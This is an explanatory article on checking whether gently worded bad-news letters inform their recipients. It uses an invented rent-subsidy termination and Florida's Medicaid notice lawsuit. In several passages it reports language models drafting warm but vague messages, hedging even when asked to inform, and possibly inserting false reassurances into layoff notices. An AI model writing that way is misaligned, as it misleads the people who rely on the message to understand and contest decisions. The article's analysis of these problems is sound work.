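# Testing whether a gently worded bad-news message still informs its reader

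## What softened bad-news messages are and what a test must find out

A bad-news message is a letter or email that tells someone about a decision or finding that will hurt them, such as the end of a housing subsidy, a refused insurance claim, a job cut, or a tumour found on a scan. People often word these messages to reduce distress, and a message worded this way is called a *softened draft*. The writer may hedge (add "may" or "possibly" to a claim), use a euphemism, frame the news positively, or leave it until late in the text.

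Business-writing courses teach writers to soften bad news. Seneca Polytechnic's *Negative Messages*, a chapter of a Canadian college textbook, recommends a set order when the reader will probably take the news badly. The writer opens with something neutral or pleasant, called a buffer, then explains, gives the news, offers an alternative and closes on goodwill. The writer may even leave the news implied. In the chapter's example, a manager turns down an employee's request to attend a conference without using the word "no", by pointing out that the dates clash with a deadline and that the team needs the employee for it. An employee who finds such a reply unclear can ask the manager about it, but someone reading a letter from a government office at home has only the letter.

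Softening has an honest purpose, and the textbook chapter lists lowering the reader's anxiety as a way to improve comprehension. But a draft can lower anxiety without informing anyone, and the sender will have trouble noticing, because they already know the news and will read it into even the vaguest sentence. A test has to find out whether a recipient who doesn't already know the news would learn what happened and what to do about it.

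### Tone and content

Researchers can measure a message's tone (how it words the news) separately from its content (what the reader learns from it), and the results suggest that they should.

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players write emails as a human-resources officer at a fictional company. In one scenario, the player must refuse a new engineer's request for a private office without putting him off the job. The researchers analysed over 600 emails by people and by large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and had a model rate each email for empathy and formality. The LLM emails were consistently formal and empathetic, while the human emails varied widely, and some were curt or openly annoyed. When LLMs rewrote the human emails, the tone became more like that of the LLMs' own emails. The researchers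 observe that many of the originals already had the right message but the wrong tone.

The rewrites often did better in the game, where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the recipients and judged whether each email achieved the *sender's* goal. Nobody tested whether a human reader came away informed. The stronger judge models also favored emails with more "tact", which the researchers define partly as not over-communicating. That may be sensible in an office dispute, but a model that judged a letter about a lost benefit the same way could mark it down for including the figures and dates the recipient needs.

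Medical messages give more direct evidence of a gap. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two physicians assess 201 AI-drafted replies to real patient messages. The physicians found strengths in building rapport in 43% of the drafts and limitations in 17%. For delivering information, they found strengths in 21% and limitations in 44%. When replies to general (non-clerical) messages fell short on information, the most common fault was failing to address what the patient needed to know.

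These drafts came from GPT-3.5, an old model with little access to patients' records, and the physicians' independent ratings agreed only moderately. Few of the messages can have been bad news in the sense meant here. In contrast, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that raters across its studies frequently found AI drafts comparable to clinicians' replies in information and better in style. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that a model's drafts are always warm and uninformative, but it does indicate that a checker can learn very little about a draft's information from a good score for warmth.

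Every combination of the two turns up in practice:

- **Kind and complete.** The Center for Civic Design's *Form letters that actually inform* recommends that a government letter open with the problem in a tone that is "friendly, but urgent". The same letter should spell out the information the office relied on and give the deadline as a date.
- **Kind and nearly empty.** Seneca Polytechnic prints a refusal that its author wrote with Microsoft's Copilot in March 2025. A customer had sought redress over a clothing company's environmental practices. The email thanks her, apologises and lists three improvements before it reaches the refusal, in a subordinate clause: "While we are unable to offer compensation or discounts at this time". It gives no reason and no way to contest the answer, and "at this time" leaves her free to think that the answer might change.
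- **Blunt and complete.** The same chapter has a two-sentence refusal of a vacation request. The employee asked for more than the 10 days allowed and should resubmit to HR.
- **Blunt and empty.** "Ineligible under program rules. Case closed." A sender could hardly be less kind, and the reader still does not know which rule, which case or what comes next.

Softening can also add false information. In May 2026, SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, reported an employment lawyer's warning that an AI tool might cushion a layoff notice with the stock line that the decision has nothing to do with performance, even when it does. Such a notice would mislead the employee about the reason for the layoff.

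### Where language models draft these messages

Insurance has the largest published numbers, but also the least consistent account of how AI is used. Kell (2025), in *How Allstate’s CIO is leaning on gen AI*, reported that all 14,000 of the insurer's claims investigators use a custom AI tool, and that generative AI helps remove jargon from 50,000 customer messages a day and make them more empathetic. In Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025), the chief executive said that 15,000 customer service agents write claims emails with AI. A spokesperson later insisted that employees draft every email and can choose whether to use AI, according to Tangermann's *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*, but the chief information officer had told a newspaper that agents check the emails and no longer write them. It is therefore unclear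 how much of the text comes from a model, and it is also unclear what share of the messages carry bad news.

In medicine the practice is better documented. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a Stanford Health Care tool, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that drafts plain-language comments on test results for a physician to review and send. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which 244 clinicians used the tool for laboratory, imaging and pathology results. Of the 93 who answered a survey, 72% reported higher-quality explanations. One called the drafts "more complete and empathetic than I historically wrote". Others complained that the tool skipped some results, and one said this matters when a value is abnormal.

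Government agencies are also starting to use AI to write to the public. The Indiana Department of Workforce Development's *DWD Enhances Unemployment Insurance Communication with AI-Powered Plain Language Tool* describes a project to rewrite 750 unemployment-insurance documents, with people verifying the output. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that drafts the appeal ruling itself, which a human referee must sign. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in the case documents, but the agency's director says staff have fixed both faults. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists a project to generate notices for recipients of SNAP, the federal food aid program, starting with New Mexico and Oregon. Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for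 public services, is working with Anthropic on tools that would draft messages to people on benefits.

We have only informed guesses about whether companies use AI to write layoff announcements. A second lawyer told SHRM that he expects some companies already draft them with programs like ChatGPT.

Most of these organisations have a person read the draft before it goes to the recipient. That person needs something to check the draft against, because reading it for general soundness may not be enough. A computer scientist who reviewed Nevada's plans warned that human reviewers could trust the tool's output too much.

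### An invented case: Dana Reyes's rent subsidy

The following case is an invention, and it serves as the worked example throughout. On 2 February 2027 a city housing office writes to Dana Reyes, who lives in a household of three, to tell her that it is ending her rent subsidy. The office has a *decision record*, its own file of what it decided, why, who decided and what rights of appeal follow. The separate facts in that record that Reyes needs make up the *fact inventory*. There are 12:

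1. The rent subsidy ends.
2. It was $640 a month.
3. The end date is 1 March.
4. The income counted was $3,410 a month.
5. The limit for a household of three is $3,200 a month.
6. The yearly income form, due 15 January, did not arrive.
7. The eligibility unit decided.
8. The income figure came from an automated data match.
9. Reyes may appeal.
10. The appeal deadline is 4 March.
11. Appeals go to the hearings office.
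12. Payments continue if she appeals before 1 March.

The office mistakenly counted income from a job that ended in December. Reyes knows the job ended, but the office does not. The counted income is only $210 over the limit, so the mistake may well decide the case.

**Draft A**

> Dear Dana Reyes,
>
> Thank you for being a valued part of our housing community. We know how much a secure home means to you and your family, and it has been a privilege to support you.
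>
> From time to time we review our programs so that help reaches the households who need it most. Following our latest review, your housing support may be changing in the coming weeks. We understand that any change can bring questions.
>
> You may have options, and our caring team is always glad to talk them through with you.
>
> With warm wishes,
> The City Housing Office

**Draft B**

> Dear Dana Reyes,
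>
> We are sorry to send you hard news. Your rent subsidy of $640 a month will end on 1 March.
>
> Our eligibility unit made this decision. It counted your income as $3,410 a month, and the limit for a household of three is $3,200. The income figure came from an automated data match. Your yearly income form, due on 15 January, did not arrive.
>
> You have the right to appeal. Appeals go to the hearings office, and the deadline is 4 March. If you appeal before 1 March, your payments will continue.
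>
> We know how much your family relies on this help, and we are sorry for the worry this letter brings.
>
> With warm wishes,
> The City Housing Office

Draft B states all 12 facts and is about 20 words longer than Draft A. On a strict count, Draft A states none. A generous marker might give partial credit for fact 1 ("may be changing") and fact 9 ("options"), but a reader who did not already know about the decision could not tell from those phrases that a subsidy stops in four weeks. A fact in the record that a draft leaves out is called an *omission*.

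Some omissions are worse than others. A *critical fact* is one whose absence alone makes a draft fail. Fact 1 is plainly critical, and fact 10 almost certainly is too, so a letter with 11 of the 12 facts can still fail. A *false pass* occurs when a check approves a draft that would leave its recipient uninformed. Any check that measured only warmth would give Draft A a false pass.

### Four questions

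Whether a letter informs its reader is too coarse a question to test, but work on plain language offers a way to divide it. The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* gives a 2014 definition, under which the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find and use it. According to the Federation's *ISO plain language standard*, the standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023 puts another requirement first, that readers get what they need. For a bad-news letter, these requirements give four questions to ask about each fact.

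1. Is the fact in the text?
2. Can the reader find it?
3. Does the reader understand it?
4. Can the reader act on it?

Fact 12 is that payments continue if Reyes appeals before 1 March. A checker can find out whether a draft includes this fact by comparing the draft with the record, without testing it on a reader. Software can attempt this comparison. Draft A omits the fact, which Draft B includes.

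Whether readers find the sentence depends on the letter's layout and length. Draft B is short and has the sentence in its own paragraph on appeals. If the same sentence were at the back of a three-page letter, under "Additional information", it would still be in the text, but many readers would never reach it. A checker can test this by giving readers the letter, asking what happens to the payments, and watching whether they locate the answer.

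Understanding is harder to observe. Draft B gives 1 March as the last day to appeal and keep the payments, and 4 March as the last day to appeal at all. A reader could find both dates and still conclude that her payments will continue if she appeals on 2 March. A *comprehension test*, which asks readers to explain a message in their own words, can expose this kind of mistake. Checking the draft against the record would miss it, since everything in the letter is correct.

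The last question concerns *actionability*, meaning how well a reader can tell from the message what to do, by when and how. Draft B is weak here. It names the hearings office but gives no address, phone number or form, so Reyes could understand every sentence and still not know where to send her appeal. The draft lacks these details because the inventory does, so checking one against the other won't reveal the gap.

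It makes sense to check first whether a fact is in the text, because that check takes little effort and a missing fact nearly settles the other three questions, though a reader may still guess the fact or phone the office to ask. If the fact is in the text, the other three questions still need to be tested.

Even a letter that passes on all four counts can report a wrong decision. The $3,410 in Draft B matches the office's record, but the figure is wrong, so comparing the letter with the record won't catch the error. Reyes can catch it because she knows when the job ended, but only if the letter shows her the number.

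## How softening leads readers to miss the news

If Dana Reyes received Draft A, she would not check the income figure. The letter's closest statement of the news is "Following our latest review, your housing support may be changing in the coming weeks." She could reasonably conclude from "may" that the office has not decided yet, and from "changing" that the payment might go up or down a little. She would then wait for the next letter until after 1 March.

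Researchers have studied softened wording in two ways. Some show people a sentence and ask what they take it to mean. Others count the soft phrases in real letters or conversations. Much of the evidence on bad news comes from these counts, which show how common softening is but not whether it misled anyone.

### Hedges

A hedge can express doubt or politeness. A forecaster who says it will "possibly" snow is unsure, but a colleague who says you are "possibly" mistaken may be quite sure and is being polite. Listeners have to guess which is meant, and if they guess wrong, they misjudge how likely the statement is to be true.

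In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) tested how people interpret the word "possibly" in bad news. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" go deaf soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They also chose whether the doctor said "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to announce the news tactfully.

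In the statement about insomnia, 17% of participants heard tact, compared with 60% in the statement about deafness. Participants who heard tact in "possibly deaf" judged that the phrase best matched a probability of 74% on average, against 55% for those who heard doubt. The 295 people who heard doubt in both statements gave almost the same figure for both conditions, as one would expect if the perceived motive drives the difference.

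The experiment can't prove cause and effect, because participants sorted themselves into the two camps. It also didn't specify what the doctor believed, so there was no right answer. Still, a single word left people with two quite different ideas of what he believed, and they were much more evenly divided when the news was worse.

Unlike the doctor, the housing office has already decided, so the correct probability in Reyes's case is 100%. If "may" works the way "possibly" does, readers who take it as tact will give estimates closer to 100% than readers who take it as doubt, but both groups will estimate too low.

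In *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (2011), Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys use these results to argue that people grow more polite as information grows more sensitive, and that beyond some point politeness makes the message less clear. Confusion is therefore most likely where it does the most harm, as when a crew is flying a plane in an emergency or a patient is choosing a treatment. The deafness result fits this argument, although its participants only imagined the stakes. However, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, patients often recognise that a doctor is understating a diagnosis, and misunderstandings arise when they take the words literally.

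Hedges are common in real bad-news letters. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) coded 161 letters that companies sent to US consumers after data breaches. In 112 letters (70%), words such as "may" or "potentially" obscured whether the breach had affected the recipient. Only 22 stated plainly that it had. In 64 letters (40%), the company wrote that it had no evidence of anyone misusing the data, which a reader can easily mistake for evidence that no misuse had occurred.

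Some of those hedges must have been honest, since a company often can't tell whose records a thief opened. The study describes wording, and its authors point out that it provides no direct evidence of how the text affected anyone's behaviour.

In *An incident may have resulted in a suspected data compromise*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues showed 99 people a breach notice from an invented bank, assembled from real notices. About 13% cited "may have happened" and "some of our customers" as reasons to think the email was a "cursory notice". But the most common reason people gave for believing the breach had affected them was that the bank had written to them at all. Some recipients of Draft A might likewise suspect bad news just because the housing office had sent a letter. Everyone read the same notice, so the survey can't separate the effect of the hedges from that of everything else.

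The evidence closest to Reyes's situation comes from focus groups held in April 2026 with people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The groups discussed new work requirements that could cost some of them their coverage. The resulting guidance, *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements*, advises agencies to avoid "may affect" and "may help you keep your Medicaid" because such phrases are vague and can make a requirement seem optional. The summary doesn't give the number of participants who misread the phrases, so this is advice based on listening to readers, not a measurement of how often they misread. It applies directly to another line of Draft A, "You may have options". Reyes has a right to appeal by a deadline, but this line makes it sound like an offer to chat.

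### Euphemisms

A euphemism like "changing" is accurate but covers too many outcomes. It describes a payment that drops from $640 to nothing as well as one that rises to $655, and a reader with no reason to expect the worst will assume something milder. The Medicaid guidance recommends the phrase "Medicaid rules are changing", but suggests combining it with "Don't lose your coverage" so that readers know what is at risk.

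Doctors sometimes call an incurable cancer "treatable". *Treatable not curable* reports interviews with 24 physicians about why they or their colleagues do this. The reasons they gave included conveying that treatment exists, conveying that cure is impossible, giving hope, and avoiding bad news. A patient who hears the word has no way of knowing which of these the doctor has in mind, though the interviews did not cover what patients understood.

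For a direct test of comprehension there is Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*. They surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair, none with medical training, about phrases that clinicians use. Three of the phrases carried bad news in words that sound pleasant or neutral in everyday English:

| Phrase | Understood it as bad news |
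|---|---|
| "Your nodes are positive" (the cancer has spread) | 67% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | 79% |
| "The findings on the X-ray were quite impressive" | 21% |

The "impressive" X-ray was the only item that most participants got wrong. The 79% marked incorrect may include people who answered that they were unsure, so the figure doesn't show how many took the phrase for good news. The results in the other two rows are less dramatic but perhaps more worrying. In a sample where 65% had a bachelor's degree, about a third of participants failed to recognise that cancer had spread, and a fifth failed to recognise a growing tumour as bad news. In an older British study that the paper cites, only 52% of 105 adults understood the phrase about the tumour.

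Clinicians probably use these phrases more out of habit than kindness, so the survey doesn't directly test softening. It does show that readers may look no further than a word's pleasant everyday meaning. The same people also judged two pairs of phrases with the same meaning, and more of them understood the plain wording both times. For example, 97% understood that they did not have an infection in their blood when told so directly, compared with 87% when told that their "blood culture was negative".

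Some evidence also suggests that a true euphemism can change what people believe. *The Impact of Perceived Etiology, Treatment Type, and Wording of Treatment Information* describes a study by Tayler and Ogden in which patients thought their illness had more serious consequences, and felt more anxious and depressed, when the doctor called it "heart failure" than when the doctor used a euphemism. So the euphemism reduced distress, as its users intend, but it also made the illness seem less serious.

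Some clinicians refer to death only as "it" in conversation, though nobody is likely to write a letter that way. Barlet, Barks and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings*, recorded meetings between clinicians and the parents of critically ill infants. They counted 406 references to death in the 33 meetings that touched on it. Only 32 of these (8%) used the words "die", "death", "dying" or "stillborn". Clinicians used these words in 5% of their references and family members in 15%. Clinicians most often used medical language instead (43% of their references), such as describing a heart-rate drop that could be "irrecoverable".

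This study also counted wording and didn't test what the parents understood. When clinicians in the transcripts used the word "die", it was often because a parent had asked them to be clear. One mother listened to a 350-word account of her baby's slowing heart. The doctor didn't say that the baby might die until she said, "I want you to say it." Reyes is reading a letter, so he can't stop the writer to ask for the same clarity.

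*Communicating prognostic uncertainty in potential end-of-life contexts* (Krawczyk and Gallagher, 2016) describes what happened when families did not get a clear answer. The researchers telephoned bereaved relatives in Vancouver four to six months after a death, 67 of them about a patient who had died in hospital. Staff had called one relative to say that the patient was not doing too well, and when the relative asked what that meant, they repeated "not well". Another relative heard that a patient was resting comfortably and learned later that this "really meant being comatose". In the interviews, 45% said they would have wanted more information about what to expect while the patient was dying.

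These accounts are memories, and every patient in the study had died, so hindsight may make the missed warnings seem clearer than they were. But it is hard to attribute the first relative's story to hindsight, because a person who suspected something and asked about it was given the same euphemism.

### Negated adjectives

Draft A does not use this device, but a writer could easily add it by writing, "The outcome of our review was not entirely favorable." Reyes might take that to mean the outcome was mostly favorable.

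A negated adjective rules out one point on a scale and leaves the rest open. A play that "wasn't terrible" could have been poor, passable or even good. The speaker relies on the listener to infer that anyone who had liked it would have said so. Friends manage this well enough because they know how the speaker usually talks, but the reader of an official letter does not know how the office usually words a refusal.

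People choose negated phrases even for the worst news. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, draw on an earlier experiment in which participants decided what a speaker would say about someone's performance. When the speaker thought it deserved no hearts out of three and wanted to be both honest and kind, participants preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". Taken literally, "wasn't terrible" contradicts what the speaker believes. The experiment did not test how listeners interpreted the phrase. Such negation may also be fairly rare outside multiple-choice tasks. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and language models write freely, 527 answers used a simple adjective to judge the performance, and only 35 of these negated it.

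Negation is harmless when the word has only one opposite. "Not survive" is hard to misread because there is nothing between surviving and dying, and "not eligible" is clear for the same reason. Barlet and colleagues still class phrases such as "not survive" as euphemisms, and these phrases made up part of the 19% of references that spoke of death in terms of life. A checker who finds a negated adjective can ask what else the sentence would allow to be true. "Not entirely favorable", for example, could describe anything from slightly mixed results to very bad ones.

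### Generalised subjects

In Draft A, the office says it reviews its programs "so that help reaches the households who need it most". The office means that Reyes's household is no longer one of them. But Reyes lost the income from a job in December and has good reason to think her household is. This sentence is the closest the draft comes to giving a reason for the decision, and it would reassure her.

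When a sentence names a group instead of the reader, she has to work out whether she belongs to it. Barlet and colleagues recorded an example in hospital, where a clinician speaking about one infant said that "these babies" could stop breathing.

The closest experiments tested the phrase "some people", which leaves unclear how many people are meant. In *When some is actually all*, Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) asked 53 students to imagine that a fellow member of a poetry club had told them, "Some people hated your poem." A second story was about a recipe. When asked whether everyone could have hated it, 58% said no, compared with 83% when "loved" replaced "hated". Bad news therefore made people more likely to suspect that "some" was a polite way of saying "all", but more than half still ruled that out.

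A follow-up suggests that recognising bad news behind polite wording takes effort. Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011), in *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, gave similar stories to 356 students and had half of them hold a pattern of dots in memory while answering. Of those without the memory task, 45% ruled out that everyone had hated their speech or trip, compared with 56% of those with it. The effect is modest and rests on two stories, and memorising dots is a poor substitute for real worries such as paying the rent. If the effect carries over to such worries, people under strain will be more inclined to take a soft phrase at face value, and people who receive bad news are often under strain.

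Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, dispute what these experiments measured. The question was whether everyone *could* have hated the speech. A student who understood that the speaker meant "not everyone" might still answer yes, because they thought the speaker was just being nice and didn't believe it. Mazzarella and colleagues reran the task with the statement and the question on separate screens. People took extra time over bad news when answering the question, where they were judging whether to believe the statement, and not while reading the statement itself.

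When testers try a letter on readers, "What did the office tell you?" and "What do you think will happen to your subsidy?" can get different answers from the same person. One reader of Draft A might correctly report that her support may be changing, and privately fear that she will lose it. Another might give the same report but expect little to change. A tester who asked only the first question would record the same answer for both.

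### News in the middle of a paragraph

In Draft A, the news is in the fourth of six sentences. Thanks, sympathy and a remark about routine reviews come before it, and more sympathy comes after. The textbook order for bad news, which opens with a buffer, is designed to produce this placement.

A reader can understand every word she reads and still miss the news. The opening thanks make the letter look like a routine mailing, which gives her little reason to read the middle closely. If she reads only the first and last lines, she learns that the office values her and is glad to talk. Some respondents in Shen and colleagues' survey made a related judgement about the bank's notice. Those who were unsure whether the breach had affected them often explained that the notice seemed "mass sent".

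Barlet and colleagues found bad news buried in speech too. In the middle of an 800-word description of brain scans, a clinician mentioned that babies with this degree of injury sometimes don't live to adulthood. In the breach letters, the buried item was more often the remedy. A credit freeze, which stops anyone opening new credit in the victim's name, is among the strongest protections, yet 118 of the 161 letters listed it as one of many options in an appendix. Of the 124 letters that offered free identity protection, only 46 used formatting to make the enrolment deadline stand out.

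Neither study checked whether anyone missed the buried item, so the evidence against burying news is weaker than the evidence against hedging it. Placement is at least easy to check by reading only the first sentence of each paragraph and looking for the decision. Drafts A and B both fail this check, but in Draft B the decision comes one sentence after the apology, and few readers would miss news that close to the top.

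### When a language model does the softening

Human writers tend to soften bad news more than good news, and readers can use this tendency to interpret a hedge. In the deafness experiment, people seem to have relied on how serious the news was to judge whether "possibly" expressed doubt or tact. That inference depends on writers hedging for reasons readers can recognise.

Zhao and Hawkins tested whether language models soften bad news as people do. They gave models the same scenarios as people, in which someone asks for an opinion of a performance and the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both. In the multiple-choice version, the larger models reproduced many human preferences, including the one for "wasn't terrible". They matched people less well when the speaker's only goal was to inform. In that case, people often chose "was bad" for a poor performance, while models sometimes still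 chose the softer phrase. An office that tells a model to put information first may therefore still get softened messages.

In the free-writing version, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies. The researchers sorted the politeness in each reply into types. One type builds rapport, for instance with a compliment. Another keeps a respectful distance through hedges and indirect phrasing. People used less of the distancing type as the performance got better, but the models kept using it even for performances the speaker liked. Human judges still preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons, though this doesn't show that the replies were easier to understand.

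Zhao and Hawkins warn that readers may mistake hedged praise for criticism, and they call for tests of whether listeners can recover what the speaker meant, but they did not run one. Their models date from 2024, and feedback on a friend's piano playing is very different from a notice about rent. The study is therefore evidence about how some older models write, and applying it to readers of official letters is an inference.

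Softening may cause a problem that a check on a single letter would miss. Suppose the housing office uses a model that hedges everything. When the office renews a subsidy, the tenant reads that her support "may be continuing", and when it ends one, she reads that her support "may be changing". After a few of these letters, she will learn that "may" is just how the office writes. She can no longer treat it as a sign of tact or doubt, and the letter that ends her subsidy will look much like the others.

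## Checking that the decision and its reasons are stated

Rereading a draft is a poor way to find an omission, because a letter can read smoothly even when a fact is missing. The check has to start from the decision record, before anyone opens the draft.

### Building the fact inventory

Suppose a caseworker recorded Dana Reyes's case in one line: "HH 3, inc 3410 > 3200, no recert form, term 3/1." Someone has to write that line out as separate facts. Two facts are separate if a draft could include one and leave out the other. "Your subsidy of $640 ends on 1 March" therefore counts as three facts (1 to 3 in the inventory), since a letter could give the amount and omit the date.

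By this standard, fact 5 is two facts. "The limit for a household of three is $3,200" gives both the limit and the number of people the office counted. The inventory can keep its numbering, but whoever marks a draft should require both facts.

Everything the office counted or compared to reach its decision belongs on the list, including things that seem too obvious to mention. For example, the office assumes that Reyes knows her household size, and she does, but she doesn't know how many people the office counted.

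To find the critical facts, the checker can take a complete letter, delete one fact at a time, and ask what the recipient would get wrong. Without the end date, Reyes might count on a March payment that never comes. Without the $640, she loses very little, because she knows how much her subsidy is. If the letter doesn't say that her income form is missing, and she did post it, she has no reason to tell anyone that she did. By this test, facts 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are critical to the decision and its reasons. Fact 8, that the income figure came from a data match, would help her work out how a mistake arose, but she could notice the mistake without it.

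### Three pass rules

With the inventory in hand, a checker can apply a rule to each of three items:

1. **The decision.** The draft says outright what will end or change, and when, and nothing elsewhere in it suggests otherwise.
2. **The people affected.** For each person the draft names, the reader can tell whether that person loses anything.
3. **The reasons.** For each ground, the draft gives the particulars that the office relied on, in enough detail for the recipient to notice if one of them is wrong.

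The last of these is the *error-spotting rule*, and it is much the hardest to pass.

Draft A, which never states a decision, fails on all three.

Draft B passes the check for the decision because it states that the subsidy "will end on 1 March". It also passes the check for who is affected, but only because a rent subsidy covers a whole home. The inventory doesn't list who loses the benefit as a separate fact, and it would need to if each member of the household held the benefit individually, as with health insurance.

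Draft B gives four reasons: the income counted, the household size, the limit and the missing form. Reyes can compare each of these with something she knows or can look up. The income figure, $3,410, points her to the job that ended. If the letter gave only the limit, she might suspect an error, but she couldn't trace it to the job. She might just as well conclude that the office counts some kind of income that she doesn't.

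Draft B has one weakness, the sentence reporting that the income form did not arrive. A strict checker would send it back because it doesn't make clear whether the missing form is a second reason for ending the subsidy or the reason the office used a data match.

Suppose the office replaced all this with "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program." The sentence is plain and unhedged, and a checker who looked only for false statements would approve it because it matches the record. But the office would send the same sentence whether the tenant's income really was too high or the office had miscounted it, so she couldn't tell from the letter whether the decision was correct.

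A checker can apply the error-spotting rule by changing one input in the record to a wrong value, such as a household of two instead of three, and asking whether the letter would read differently. If it wouldn't, the reader can't spot that error from the letter.

The rule's usefulness depends on what the recipient knows. Reyes knows when her job ended, but she may not know whether the office counts income before or after tax. A figure she can't interpret satisfies the rule but doesn't help her much.

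### What Florida's Medicaid notices said

Florida used almost the same sentence about income, and some worse ones. The resulting lawsuit, *Chianne D. v. Harris*, provides the most detailed evidence available of how generic reasons affect the people who receive them.

During the Covid pandemic, federal rules kept states from removing most people from Medicaid. That protection ended on 31 March 2023, and over the next year Florida's Department of Children and Families rechecked the eligibility of more than 4 million people. By March 2024 it had ended coverage for 497,918 people because of their income and had not reinstated them. Recipients sued in August 2023, arguing that the termination notices violated their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice before the government takes away such a benefit.

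Judge Marcia Morales Howard held a six-day trial without a jury in July and August 2024 and ruled on 6 January 2026. Her ruling, *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026), is 273 pages long. She attributed the length to how confusing the notices were and wrote that the legal question was not close.

Software assembled each notice from templates. The software or a caseworker selected up to three reason codes, and each code printed a stock sentence that the caseworker couldn't edit. Caseworkers handled around 400 to 600 cases a month and did not see the notices before they went out. The department allowed several codes for people who lost coverage over income:

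| Stock reason, as worded before December 2023 | What it left the reader unable to tell |
|---|---|
| "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program" | Which income, household size or limit the department had used |
| "remain eligible for Medicaid under a different Medicaid coverage group" | That the new coverage could be far more limited |
| "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program" | That income was the reason at all |
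| "Eligibility requirements not met" | Which requirement |

The middle two sound like good news. They work like euphemisms, though nobody seems to have chosen them to spare anyone's feelings. The "other program" was usually Medically Needy, which covers a family only after it has met a share of its medical costs. Several officials testified that this was not the same type of assistance as full Medicaid. One explained that caseworkers used the vaguer codes out of habit: "sometimes your fingers do the talking".

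In December 2023 the department lengthened some of the sentences. In one, it now told readers that they did not qualify "due to income and/or a change in your household circumstances". The plaintiffs' lawyers asked an official how a recipient could tell which requirement they had failed, and she answered, "They wouldn't be able to know."

Many notices also cited a law. For the high-income code, the software's table supplied a rule on temporary cash assistance, which has nothing to do with Medicaid eligibility. A checker who confirmed only that a notice gave a reason and cited a law would have passed a notice with this error.

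### Chianne D.'s notice

The lead plaintiff, Chianne D., had a newborn son and a young daughter with cystic fibrosis. Her April 2023 notice was 11 pages long and had eight sections on health benefits. The section that ended coverage for her and her daughter was on page eight. It gave the reason that they were receiving the same type of assistance from another program, and it did not mention income.

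The notice was inconsistent about who was affected. An early section listed all four family members, including the baby, as ineligible for Medicaid, but page seven correctly listed the baby as eligible. The department's sections often named relatives whose own eligibility was not in question, and nothing on the page made this clear. When Chianne D. phoned to ask why her son was ineligible, a call-center agent from the most highly trained tier looked through the notice and told her that the household's income was too high, even though the agent had said earlier in the call that the baby's coverage was open.

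Chianne D. testified that she did understand from the notice that coverage was ending for her and her daughter, when it would end, that the reason was income, and that she could ask for a hearing. She would have passed a comprehension test limited to those points. In later calls she also learned the exact income that the department had counted.

Chianne D. still couldn't find the mistake, because it wasn't in the income figure. Women who had just had a baby were entitled to 12 months of coverage whatever they earned. A computer error had ended hers after two months and moved her into the category for parents, which has an income limit. Neither the notice nor any of the agents mentioned the change of category. She withdrew her appeal in June 2023 without knowing that she was still eligible. Her lawyers later told her that she was. The department found out from the lawsuit and restored her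 coverage that September, backdated to June.

The critical fact was the eligibility category in her case and the income figure in Reyes's. The sender can't know in advance which input is wrong, or it would have corrected the error, so the inventory has to include every input the decision rested on.

The department made two errors in the case of another plaintiff, A.V., according to The Florida Trib's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026). It counted six people in her household instead of eight, which lowered the income limit from $6,110 a month to $4,868. It also recorded the family's income as $6,456.99 a month when they had reported $4,727.10. The reported income was below both limits. A.V.'s mother could have quickly caught both errors if the notice had included these numbers, but it gave none of them.

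It is hard to say how common such mistakes were. The department received 11,134 requests for Medicaid hearings between April 2023 and 1 May 2024, and Morales Howard calculated that nearly half led to some change in the person's eligibility. The department made most of those changes before any hearing, and the person then withdrew the request. People who appeal are more likely than others to have been wronged, and some changes may have reflected new information, so one can't assume the same rate for all 497,918. The rate does indicate that recipients who questioned a decision often had good reason to.

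### What the court ordered

Morales Howard barred the state from ending anyone's coverage over income unless its notice met a standard close to the three pass rules above. The notice must state unambiguously that coverage will end and for whom, with reasons for each person that are specific enough to check. For decisions based on income, she required:

- the household size and the countable income that the state used;
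- the eligibility category the person had been in and, if it changed, the reason for the change;
- enough information to work out which categories the state tested and which income limits it applied.

The state had argued that recipients should already know their category. Morales Howard replied that a recipient may know which category she belongs in without knowing which one the state put her in.

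She allowed the state to give the income limits through a link to a table, because its computer system apparently didn't save the limit it had applied. But she required the table to show limits with Medicaid's income disregard already added. Medicaid subtracts this disregard from a person's income before comparing the rest with the limit, so readers who compared their full income with the unadjusted limit could wrongly conclude that they were over it. Adding the disregard to the limit gives the same result as subtracting it from income.

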